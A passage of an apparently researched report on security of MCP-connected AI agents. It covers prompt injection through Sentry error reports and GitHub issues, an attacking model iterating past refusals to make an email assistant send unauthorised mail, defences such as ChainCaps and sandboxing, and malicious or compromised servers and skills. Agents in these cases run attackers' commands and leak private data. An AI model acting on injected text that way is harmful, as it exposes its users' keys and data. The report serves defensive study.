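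Sentry has a point, because web pages have to be able to submit reports without a secret key, and genuine error reports contain so many commands and so much installation advice that a filter can't reliably pick out the hostile ones. The string filter will stop only an attacker who reuses the same text. It would be more useful for Sentry's MCP server to label which text came from an outside report and which is Sentry's own advice, which its software can track without judging the content. A label would not force a model to act safely, but the host could use it, for example by asking the developer before running any command that follows outside text. Other services could do the same, since Cloudflare and Datadog use the same kind of public key, according to TechSpective (2026).

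Labels are easy to lose when one agent reports to another. In an August follow-up described by SecurityWeek, Tenet attacked through Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer read a crafted report, adopted the fake fix as its own, and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. Tenet had another AI agent devise the attack in a laboratory test. Whenever the target refused, its refusal revealed what wording it would accept, and the attacking agent tried again.

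Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop that could send a user's data to a remote server, and Anthropic fixed it. That flaw was separate, and fixing it does not stop an agent from treating a false error report as genuine. To address that problem, Tenet released configuration files for Cursor and Claude Code. According to Forkast, their main protection is to block all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses. This is an ordinary firewall rule, though stricter than most developers would choose, and it works even if the model does not detect the attack.

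### The GitHub demonstration and the lethal trifecta

Invariant Labs had shown much the same weakness a year earlier. In May 2025 it connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server, through an account with both public and private repositories (where GitHub stores each project's code). Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers used one to ask for information about the owner's other projects. When the owner told the agent to look at the open issues, it read this one, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read.

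In both attacks, an outsider wrote instructions in a place open to the public, and the agent carried them out using its owner's access. Neither attack required a malicious server or a stolen password.

The software developer Simon Willison named the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An agent is open to data theft if it reads untrusted content, has access to private data and has some way to send data out. Without any one of these, the theft fails:

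| Part removed | GitHub demonstration | Sentry attack | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent never reads the stranger's issue | The agent never reads the false report | Help with reports from outside |
| Private data | The agent's key opens only the public repository | The agent runs on a machine that holds no credentials | Work across projects or with live services |
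| A way out | The agent's key can read but not post | The machine can't connect to the attacker's server | Posting replies, or reaching new sites |

The last column shows why so many agents have all three. People usually connect an agent to a bug tracker so that the agent will read outside reports, compare them with private code and post an answer.

A list of approved addresses would not have stopped the GitHub demonstration, because the data left through GitHub, which any developer would approve. Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session, so that an agent that has read an issue in a public repository can't go on to read a private one.

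The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. An agent with no private data and no way to send data out can still be made to delete files or write a flaw into the code it is working on, because those attacks need only untrusted content and an agent that can take actions.

### Separating trusted text from untrusted text

Auditing servers before installing them would not have helped in either case, since neither server was malicious. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) surveys existing defences for agents and finds that most either audit what an agent installs or isolate the agent or parts of its work. A smaller group trains the model to distinguish instructions from data.

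Two common defenses rely on a model to separate instructions from data. One uses a classifier, a small model that reads incoming text and flags attacks. The other trains the agent's own model to disregard instructions in what its tools return. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested both on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One email falsely claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine.

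Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers could not tell the emails apart. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The test is hard for them because the false claims contain none of the phrases these classifiers learn to detect, such as "ignore all instructions", but an attacker can easily leave those phrases out.

Extra training to resist prompt injection made a Llama model behave worse. When the user had asked only for a summary, the ordinary model replied to 54.0% of the emails containing the false claim, and the trained version, SecAlign, replied to 88.2%. Both rates were only three or four percentage points lower for the neutral emails, so the false claim had little effect. The main fault was that both models sent emails nobody had asked for. On an older set of 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything,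 but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model.

A stricter method uses two models. One sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The other reads outside text but can't call tools. Ordinary software passes results between them in a restricted form. With Sentry, the reading model might return only a file name and a line number, which leaves no room for a command. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also discard any other details in the report that might help fix the error. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to such designs for this reason. If an email says that the department head has approved a refund, an agent that can't act on outside text will ignore the approval even when it is real.

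### Permissions that shrink along a chain of calls

Another approach lets the model read everything but limits where the data can go afterwards. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each step, but the steps together send confidential salaries out by email. Jiang and colleagues call this permission laundering.

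Their remedy is a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and attaches a budget to every piece of data. The budget is the set of places the data may still go, such as the user's screen, a particular folder or a particular web address. When a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the program calculates the new budget as

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

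Here Pass(*t*) lists every destination that the tool's output may ever be allowed to reach, and ∩ keeps only the destinations on every list. If the salaries may go only to the screen, and the web figures may go to the screen or into an email, the summary may go only to the screen. The program then blocks the email, however many times the agent has rewritten the text. An intersection can't add a destination, so no chain of calls can give data a permission that one of its sources lacked. A person can still grant an exception with a single-use signed token.

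The program can't determine which words in the model's context influenced a given call, so it keeps one budget for the whole context, which shrinks whenever restricted data enters. This is safe, but it can block harmless actions. After an agent has read one salary, even an unrelated email may fail. In a set of difficult but harmless tasks, the program wrongly interfered in 45% of cases, and in 20% when it reset the budget between tasks.

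Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, three times each. Attacks succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs without the program, depending on the model, and in at most 4.8% with it. The agents still completed at least 96% of the ordinary tasks. These results depend on the manifests, files that state where each tool's data comes from and where it may go. In a separate test, the program blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests, but with naive manifests it blocked only 27.3% and let the agents finish just half of the ordinary tasks. A company with fifty servers would have to write and maintain fifty good manifests, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the 0.13 milliseconds the program typically adds to each call.

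ChainCaps suits the GitHub case well, because it blocks the pull request if private code may not go to a public repository. It suits the Sentry case much less well, because it checks only calls to MCP servers, while a coding agent usually runs commands with a tool built into the host. Even if the host sent those commands through ChainCaps, the package, once running, would read the developer's keys directly from the computer. Some attacks of this type still succeeded in the tests, with the agent writing a script to run later or moving data through the command line. Forbidding all commands after the agent has read an error report would close the gap, but it would also stop the agent from running the tests that show whether its fix works.

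### Isolation borrowed from operating systems

Operating systems have dealt with the remaining gap for decades. They run programs that may be faulty or hostile without relying on them to behave well. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) propose treating the language model the same way, as an untrusted user whose every action needs approval from software that the model can't influence.

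Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose agents that run on the user's own computer: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. An operating system, by contrast, gives each program its own memory, so one program can't read or alter another's data except through explicit channels. They suggest an equivalent for agents, in which each tool call gets a fresh context with only the data it needs, but none of the four agents does this.

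The proposal also includes having an agent summarise or clean a tool's output before passing it on. This looks like its weakest part, because Seer was in effect a model that read untrusted reports and passed on its conclusions, and the attack survived that process.

Sandboxing, which restricts the files and connections a program can reach, is more dependable. IronClaw runs tools in a sandbox that can open only the agent's working folder and contact only approved addresses, but the sandbox doesn't cover tools that come through an MCP server. NemoClaw avoids this gap by putting the whole agent in a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study because the companies that make them control the environment more tightly. In the Sentry attack, however, the agents ran the attacker's package with the developer's full permissions, which suggests that this control is often not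 tight enough.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a sandbox helps. In its design, one component plans actions, a second approves or rejects them, a third carries them out and a fourth reviews the record afterwards. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly, 30.8% under the design without its sandbox, and 7.7% with the sandbox included. The approval step therefore stopped most attacks, and the sandbox stopped about three-quarters of those that got through.

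None of these designs keeps false information from misleading the model. *Agent libOS* (2026), a similar design, does not claim to stop untrusted text from changing a model's plan. It only controls what the model can do to carry out the new plan.

### Whether agents will always fall for injections

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better models will never fully remove this problem. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a patient's results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. On this view, a prompt injection makes a false claim about one of these things that, if true, would make the agent's action appropriate. It need not contain an instruction, and could say only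 "Your manager has already approved this."

The proof assumes that some action is right in one situation and wrong in another, that an attacker can make the wrong situation look exactly like the right one, and that the agent cannot check which situation it is in. If the agent takes the action with probability *p* given what it sees, it carries out the attack with probability *p* in the wrong situation and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p* in the right one. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

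The proof is correct and quite simple, and it applies to any agent, however intelligent, because the agent lacks information. But as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, it does not show that such a pair of situations exists everywhere. They argue for that only informally, on the grounds that attackers can invent endless contexts while each method of checking covers only some of them. This argument is convincing for an assistant that handles all of someone's email, but less so for an agent with one narrow job, whose designer can list the claims that matter and provide a check for each.

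If attacks are rare, an agent that always acts will seldom make a mistake, so the result doesn't mean that an agent must be wrong half the time. The designer can also choose which error to risk. For example, an agent might confirm meetings freely and refuse every unverified payment, which would annoy some honest suppliers but prevent theft through such payments.

Their best-known experiment shows how easily the premises can hold in practice. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to another copy that was working as an email assistant, and revised them after each failure. The attacking copy eventually got the assistant to send an email the user had not authorised in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails written without this process. The usual trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user. The set-up favoured the attacker because the assistant had instructions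 to act by itself and not to ask the user whether to send. Asking the user is one of the checks that would have defeated the trick.

Another of their experiments, which had no attacker, is more encouraging because a clearer instruction from the user prevented most of the failures. A colleague's email made two requests, one that the user had authorised and one, to write to an outsider, that the user had not. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

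Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore recommend that the model judge what is appropriate while separate software verifies the claims it relies on, for example through a cryptographic proof of who sent a message. For the false Sentry report, such software could check with Sentry's own systems whether Sentry had written the advice, but it could not verify that a real crash had occurred, because any visitor could have submitted the report. An agent that wrongly believes in a crash wastes some time reading code. The serious harm came from running a stranger's command, and a developer can prevent that by requiring approval for such commands, though this causes some interruptions when the advice is genuine.

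## Malicious and compromised servers in registries and hosting services

The servers in the Sentry and GitHub attacks worked as their makers intended, but a server's code can also become malicious after the user has approved it. This happened in September 2025 with a package called `postmark-mcp`. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

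### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send password resets, receipts and other email from their software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub so that agents could send these emails too. Postmark says it had not published this server on npm, so the name was free there. Anyone with an account can publish on npm. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) describes how another developer copied the code and uploaded it under the same name.

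Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first release to 15 September. About fifteen working versions followed within two days. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that blind-copied (BCC) every email to an outside address. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package without replying, and it was gone from npm by 25 September. Copies that were already installed kept forwarding email until users removed them.

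Koi warned that a tool like this can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious, but this one was clean for only two days. Fifteen versions suggest careful maintenance, though a developer can publish that many in an afternoon. The case was also only partly a rug pull, because anyone who installed the package after 17 September got the malicious code from the start. Their mistake was trusting a familiar name.

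Earlier approval did not protect the first users because they had approved a package name rather than specific code. If a configuration entry names a package without a version, the host can fetch a newer release without anyone deciding to update. The change was also invisible to the model, because the tool kept its name and inputs and returned a success message with the visible recipient and subject after each email.

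Reading every call in full would not have revealed the extra recipient, because the server added it after receiving the call and the arguments the user saw were correct. This is a serious limit on checking calls before they are sent, although such a check would have caught the altered recipient in Invariant Labs' email experiment. Snyk advised users to block the attacker's domain on their networks, but that would probably not have stopped the copies, since Postmark's machines delivered the email. Searching the email logs for the extra address, which Koi and Snyk also recommended, was a better way to find out what had leaked.

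Nobody knows how many people the package affected. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gave a total of 1,643. The figures are close because the package existed for only about ten days. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation, which gave 300 organisations sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi called this a "guestimate" and had no measurement to support the one-fifth share.

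Even 300 may be far too high. Tenable's *Download pumping* found that mirrors, security scanners and other automated systems downloaded each new version of its test packages on npm about 135 times. If all 19 versions of `postmark-mcp` from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18 reached npm, that rate would produce nearly 2,600 downloads, well above the actual total. Tenable ran its test some months later, so the rate for `postmark-mcp` may have been lower. Still, the download count is compatible with very few human users, and neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim. For anyone who did use the package, the damage could be severe, because a password-reset email can be enough to take over an account.

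### Changing the text, or changing someone else's server

An operator can carry out a rug pull by changing only a tool's description. Suppose a user approves a remote currency converter with an honest description. A week later, the operator adds an instruction for the model to put the user's recent messages in the converter's "note" field. This is delayed tool poisoning, and a scanner that checked the description at installation would have found nothing wrong.

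The operator of a remote server can also show the altered text to a few chosen users, or for an hour, and then restore the original. Shen and colleagues point out that attackers can hide instructions in the input schema's descriptions of individual fields as well as in the main description.

Sometimes the server's author is a victim too. In November 2025 a worm (malicious code that spreads by itself) infected packages on npm, including the MCP server of Postman, which makes developer tools and is unrelated to Postmark. *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes the malicious code as stealing tokens and lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 as affected.

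After the `postmark-mcp` attack, Semgrep's main advice was to use only servers that come directly from their developers. This would have prevented that attack, but the infected Postman server did come from its real developer, and the tampered releases of the LiteLLM gateway appeared under the real developer's package name.

### The Smithery flaw

A hosting service adds another party that can change a server. Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also runs many of them on its own infrastructure, so users can connect to a web address instead of installing anything. In June 2025 GitGuardian, a company that specialises in finding leaked credentials, found a flaw in how Smithery built these servers.

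Developers hosting a server on Smithery supplied a GitHub repository with the code and a settings file. One setting specified the folder to build the server from, and Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the developer's repository. GitGuardian's researchers specified a folder outside it, and the build then included files from the build machine's home directory, which the researchers could read.

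One of the files, used for storing finished server images, held a credential for Fly.io, the cloud company whose machines ran the hosted servers. Fly.io used the same type of credential for storing images and for controlling machines, with only the permissions differing, and this credential had permission to do both. It covered 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some parts of Smithery's own service.

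The researchers used the credential to run a harmless command with full administrator rights on a hosted machine. They also used it to record the traffic arriving at a hosted server, which included an API key that a client had sent. The credential could reach thousands of servers, which is what GitGuardian's summary means by saying that the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers". The researchers did not collect keys from that many servers, though the same method should have worked on the others.

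GitGuardian reported the attack on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix on 15 June, and GitGuardian praised its speed. GitGuardian published the details in October and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. However, its account does not describe a search of Smithery's logs, so an earlier intrusion remains possible.

An attacker with the credential could have rewritten an honest author's server without changing its name, web address or tool descriptions. The altered server could then have stolen the keys that clients sent or put hidden instructions in its replies. Some users' own computers were also at risk. Shen and colleagues cite a flaw (CVE-2025-6514) in `mcp-remote`, a widely used library for connecting to remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the machine that connected to it.

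### What registry review catches

The largest known wave of malicious add-ons for agents involved skills rather than MCP servers. The general-purpose agent OpenClaw gets skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, and it doesn't use MCP's messages. But users trust skills in the same way as servers. They install one from a stranger, and the agent then uses it with the user's permissions. In early 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc. The documentation for these skills said that the user had to install another program first, and that program stole passwords and other credentials. By 16 February, among more than 10,700 skills, Koi had found 824 malicious ones, but their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%.

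ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check each skill. OpenClaw says the scan combines a database of known malware with a language model that reads the whole package. ClawHub automatically approves skills the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw described the system as "not a silver bullet", because an instruction in ordinary language has no virus signature.

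Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that were still available between February and May 2026. One contained a known malware installer followed by 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Two others used much the same false installation instructions as more than 300 of the ClawHavoc skills, yet one had a "pass" verdict and the other had no verdict. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the proportion of malicious skills that get through can't be estimated from these five. But the screening missed a trick that researchers had publicly documented in February, which suggests that it was still quite weak in May.

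A skill called money-radar posed a harder problem for reviewers because its publisher could change what the agent recommended without changing the skill. It claimed to give advice on banks and brokers, and each time someone used it, the agent downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. The skill told the agent to use the publisher's referral links, which earned the publisher money. If the publisher edited the list, daily scans of the package would still have examined the same harmless-looking file. Unit 42 recommends monitoring an agent's outgoing connections and comparing them with a skill's documentation, which could at least show a reviewer that the advice came from outside the package.

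### Pinning a version and waiting before updating

Users can keep some control over updates by pinning a server, which means naming an exact version in the configuration. Someone who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have kept a working email server and never received the malicious update. Pinning does not protect someone whose first install is a malicious version, and it blocks security fixes until someone changes the version number.

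Version checks have to use the registry's version number. In the code Snyk published for `postmark-mcp` 1.0.18, the server reported its version to MCP clients as 1.0.0, while the package's settings file listed 1.0.14. A client that relied on the version the server reported could have missed every update.

Pinning the server to one version also does not pin the libraries it uses. `postmark-mcp` listed five libraries, each with a range of acceptable versions, so a fresh installation could have brought in a newly compromised library even if the server itself had not changed. Developers can pin the libraries too with a lockfile, which records the exact version of each one and usually a hash of its contents.

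Tenable recommends waiting three or four days before accepting any new package or version, because security companies usually detect malicious ones within a couple of days. This is sensible advice, and npm is adding support for it, but it would not have stopped the malicious version of `postmark-mcp`. That version appeared on 17 September and Koi publicly warned about it on 25 September, so a company with a four-day wait would have accepted it on the 21st. A two-week wait would have kept it out, but would also leave known flaws unpatched for two weeks whenever an update fixes something urgent. A company could reasonably make exceptions for such fixes, provided that someone checks them.

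### What a hash catches

A client can detect changes to a tool's text with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Suppose a server offers a tool called `send_email`, with the description "Sends one email" and a schema containing fields for the recipient, subject and body. When the user approves the tool, the client calculates a hash of the whole definition, including the schema, and stores the result, which begins with 4e91.

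If the operator later adds a sentence to the description, the client computes a completely different hash the next time it checks. The client can then withhold the tool and show the user the old and new text side by side, which would catch the altered currency converter.

If the operator changes only the server's code, not the definition, so that it copies every email to a stranger, the description is still "Sends one email" and the fields are the same. The hash therefore still begins with 4e91, and the client raises no alert. This is essentially what happened with `postmark-mcp`. Snyk found that the BCC line was the only notable code difference between the clean version 1.0.15 and the malicious 1.0.18.

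A hash of the entire package would have changed, but it is available only when the user has the package:

| What changes after approval | Hash of the tool definition | Hash of the installed package |
|---|---|---|
| A remote server's description | Changes | No package to check |
| A local server's code, as in `postmark-mcp` | Stays the same | Changes |
| A remote server's code, as the Smithery flaw allowed | Stays the same | No package to check |
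| Data that installed software downloads each time it runs, as in money-radar | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A user who sees a changed hash learns only that something is different. Honest developers also reword descriptions and update code, so if a client only announces each change, users will learn to click "accept" without checking. Showing the exact difference makes the decision much easier. A reviewer comparing the two versions of `postmark-mcp` would have seen a new line containing an unfamiliar email address. Few malicious updates will be that easy to spot, especially if the attacker spreads the change across a large release.

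### Signed definitions and private allowlists

A hash shows whether a tool definition has changed, but a digital signature can also show who wrote it. The author signs the definition with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the author issued it and that nobody has altered it since. *ETDI* (2025) proposes signed tool definitions for MCP as a defence against rug pulls and tools that imitate trusted ones. It also proposes linking the definitions to OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain limited access to an account without receiving the password, so that a central identity provider can help confirm a tool's identity and permissions.

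If authors signed their tools, the developer who copied Postmark's server could not have produced Postmark's signature. But Postmark had no official npm package for users to compare it with, so the signature would have helped only if clients refused unsigned tools or users knew which signature to expect. Signing would also stop an intruder at a hosting service from altering a tool's description, as long as the author kept the secret key elsewhere.

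Signing is weaker against an author who turns malicious, since the author can sign the new definition too. Neither a signature on the definition nor a hash of it covers the server's code. Declared permissions would not have exposed the BCC line in `postmark-mcp` either, because the server already needed permission to send email and the attack required no other permission.

A company's most practical control is probably a private allowlist of the servers its agents may use. The company can keep its own copies of approved packages and have employees install from those instead of directly from npm. It can then pin versions, compare hashes and enforce a waiting period in one place. An allowlist that contains only names is much less useful, because it would have let `postmark-mcp` go from version 1.0.15 to 1.0.16 without review.

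Someone also has to review each server and every update to it. A reviewer would have been right to approve version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp`, which was a working email server, but the next version would have needed another review. A company with fifty servers could face several such updates a week. Blocking known malware takes less work but comes late. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record for `postmark-mcp`, appeared on 26 September, after the developer had deleted the package. Koi adds that developers often install MCP servers without telling their security team, and an allowlist can't protect a company if its employees can bypass it.

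A company can approve the operator of a remote server but can't inspect the code the server will run tomorrow. It can still limit the access a compromised server would have. GitGuardian found that most MCP servers use long-lived API keys, which an attacker can keep using until someone replaces them. GitGuardian recommends OAuth tokens instead because they can have narrower permissions and expire sooner, so a stolen token can do less damage. It also notes that attackers stole OAuth tokens in bulk from the sales software company Salesloft in 2025.

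## The dispute over configurations that launch commands

On 15 April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells software security tools, published evidence that many AI applications had let outsiders, instead of the user, decide which program to run as a server. In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, OX Security blamed the official MCP software kits, which start whatever program a server entry in the configuration names. Anthropic replied that this was how the kits should work. The dispute is about whether to assume that the owner wrote the configuration, and whose code should check it.

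### Why a server entry contains a command

Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) specifies that the client launches a local server, so the server's settings entry has to name a program and its arguments. Cantina, a security company, found that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs pass the program's name and arguments to the operating system without checking what the program is.

The client can only find out whether it has started an MCP server by sending a message and waiting for the reply. If the program is something else, the client reports an error, but the program has already run. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, describes this as "Execute first, validate second." That is accurate but a little unfair, because no client can get a reply from a program that isn't running. The client could, however, check the configuration entry before launching the program,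 for example against a list of approved servers.

The lack of a check does no harm when users write the entries on their own laptops, because someone who can edit those settings can usually start any program there anyway. But if a company hosts an agent builder on the web, with a page for adding MCP servers, a visitor can enter a command of their own. The application passes the entry to the kit, and the command runs on the company's machine with the application's permissions, which may include access to its keys and its customers' conversations. The application has become a confused deputy, because it used its permissions for a visitor who had no right to run anything on that machine.

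### How outsiders reached the setting

The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let developers configure their own STDIO server, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws, in products that let outsiders supply the command:

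| How the outsider supplied the command | Products and CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| Through the application's web interface, without logging in | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) |
| Through the web interface, after logging in | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) |
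| By getting past a filter on program names | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
| By requesting STDIO where the web page offered only remote servers | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) |
| By using prompt injection to change a settings file | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |

Requiring a login did not always stop attackers. Bisheng let anyone register an account, and LangFlow, which has the same weakness but no CVE number in the advisory, gave every visitor a working session token. Keeping the application off the internet did not always protect it either, because a malicious web page could reach a copy of GPT Researcher running on the visitor's computer and make it run a command.

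DocsGPT and the agent platform Letta AI had left STDIO off the page where users add servers, but their backends still accepted it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how researchers ran commands on Letta's production servers by changing the request that its page sent. Both companies have since fixed their official sites. In all, OX Security ran commands on six live platforms.

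The April announcement also counts registries of MCP servers as a route of attack, because nine of the eleven that the researchers tried accepted a harmless test server posing as a malicious one. This is a weakness in the registries, but it has little to do with how the kits handle commands, because someone who installs a malicious server runs hostile code even if they typed the configuration entry themselves.

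By 1 May, LiteLLM, DocsGPT, Flowise and Bisheng had released fixes, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Windsurf and Langchain-Chatchat had not confirmed any.

### What the 200,000 and the 150 million count

OX Security found 7,374 vulnerable installations through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. VentureBeat reports that the researchers extrapolated from these to estimate a total of 200,000. Some of the installations that Shodan did not show are presumably inside company networks, where outsiders would have more trouble reaching them.

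"Servers" is also misleading here. STDIO connects two programs on one machine and doesn't listen for calls from the internet, so Shodan can find only the web interfaces of applications that start MCP servers. Smimite points out in a review of the advisory that the affected products are all hosts or similar software, and that the flaw is in how they launch servers. The flaw doesn't make a server written with the official kit, for example one for a bug tracker, vulnerable.

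The 150 million figure is a sum of downloads, which flyingpenguin breaks down into 73 million for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a popular library for building MCP software. Installing FastMCP normally also downloads the Python kit, so the total counts some installations twice. Automated downloads inflate it further. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* treats the figure as a researcher's estimate.

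A bigger problem is that counting downloads doesn't show whether a stranger can supply the command. A developer who uses the Python kit to connect an agent to one fixed server adds to the 150 million downloads but is not exposed to this attack. The figure shows roughly how widely a change to the kits would spread, which matters to OX Security's argument, but it does not measure how many systems are in danger, and neither figure counts victims.

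### The case for a check in the kits

OX Security argues that the kits run any command they receive, that many developers will let strangers supply the command, and that a check in the kits would protect every product built on them.

Nobody disputes the first. LangChain's MCP adapter and FastMCP pass entries to the official kit unchanged, so they behave in the same way.

There is also good evidence for the second. Independent teams made much the same mistake in a dozen products, and the advisory lists five more flaws of this type that other researchers had reported. Carter Rees, an AI executive interviewed by VentureBeat, argues that when so many teams fail alike it "stops being a developer mistake". But the evidence doesn't show what share of developers make the mistake. More than 32,000 repositories depend on this software, according to flyingpenguin. Many of them probably accept server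 entries only from their owners.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the check would be. OX Security suggested several, including a default allowlist of permitted programs, but its own researchers got past the allowlists that Upsonic and Flowise already had.

Another suggestion was a "dangerous mode" flag that a developer would have to set before the kit accepted arbitrary commands. Anyone building a page where users add their own servers would have set the flag, so it might not have prevented any of the flaws in the table, but the developer would at least have learned that a server entry is a command. React, a library for building web pages, provides a good precedent. It displays text as plain text by default, and a developer who wants to insert raw HTML has to use a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. Developers still misuse it, but they can hardly do so without noticing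 the name, and reviewers can search for it.

The most promising suggestion is to start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares in advance what will run. This would have blocked attacks through the web forms, provided that attackers could not add manifests of their own.

The history of database libraries offers some support for OX Security's view. Websites used to paste visitors' text straight into database queries, so a visitor could write text that changed the query. Library developers added parameterised queries, which send the text separately so that the database never treats it as part of the command. Every developer who uses this feature benefits from a fix made once, in the library.

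But those libraries still run whatever query the developer gives them. If a website let strangers type entire queries, most programmers would blame the website. An STDIO entry is more like an entire query than a piece of text inside one, because the visitor supplies the command itself. The nearest equivalent to a parameterised query would be a function that takes the name of an approved server and looks up the command. A kit could include this function and still accept any command.

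### The case for leaving it to applications

The only on-the-record comment from Anthropic that VentureBeat found was the word "expected". In a longer reply to OX Security, quoted by flyingpenguin, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and said that "this design does represent a secure default".

VentureBeat reconstructs the reasoning behind this position as follows. STDIO exists to start programs the user chooses, and anyone who can edit the configuration already has permission to run programs on that machine. A limit in the kits would either break the transport or move the attack into the program the kit starts, so applications have to check what outsiders send them.

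STDIO exists to start programs, but MCP, the standard that Anthropic created, could work without starting them. In its current specification, only starting and stopping the server depends on the standard streams, the built-in text channels between the client and the server. The same messages would work over another local connection to a server that the user had started separately. But users would then have to start every server by hand, which would remove much of the convenience.

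The claim about permission holds for a laptop but fails for the web applications in the table, where visitors could edit the configuration without having any rights to the machine. This failure nevertheless supports Anthropic's conclusion, because only the application can distinguish an administrator from a stranger. The application can check who is logged in and what they are allowed to do, whereas the kit receives the name of a program and cannot determine who typed it.

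Flowise's developers restricted which programs a configuration entry could name, but the researchers got around this by putting their command in the arguments of a permitted program. This method doesn't work against a list of complete commands with fixed arguments, so it is a weaker objection to checks in general than to lists of program names.

A comparison with ordinary functions for starting programs also supports Anthropic's position. Python's `subprocess` module and the `spawn` function in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, start whatever program the developer names. When a website passes a visitor's text to one of them, security researchers normally report a flaw in the website rather than in the function. The TypeScript MCP kit calls `spawn` with the shell turned off, which prevents special characters in an argument from starting a second command but doesn't help when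 the attacker chooses the first one.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a developer who calls `spawn` knows that it starts a program, while one who builds a page for adding MCP servers may think of the entry as connection details, like a database address. However, the entry has a field called `command`, which is a fairly strong sign that it starts a program too.

LangChain's maintainers gave OX Security much the same answer as Anthropic, saying that application authors must "validate and sanitize inputs from untrusted sources". This advice is not very good. Sanitising means removing the dangerous parts of an input, as Flowise's developers tried to do, but when the input is a choice of program to run, that leaves little behind. It would be clearer to tell developers never to accept a command from anyone who isn't already allowed to run one.

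Anthropic seems right that the flaws were in the applications, but OX Security also seems right that the kits could have made them rarer with little downside. A warning in the name of a setting and a function for choosing from approved servers would not break the transport or limit what a user can run at home.

### What changed in the kits and their documentation

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic updated its security policy, advising developers to use STDIO adapters with caution. The researchers said this "didn't fix anything", and VentureBeat found no change to the kits' behaviour by 1 May.

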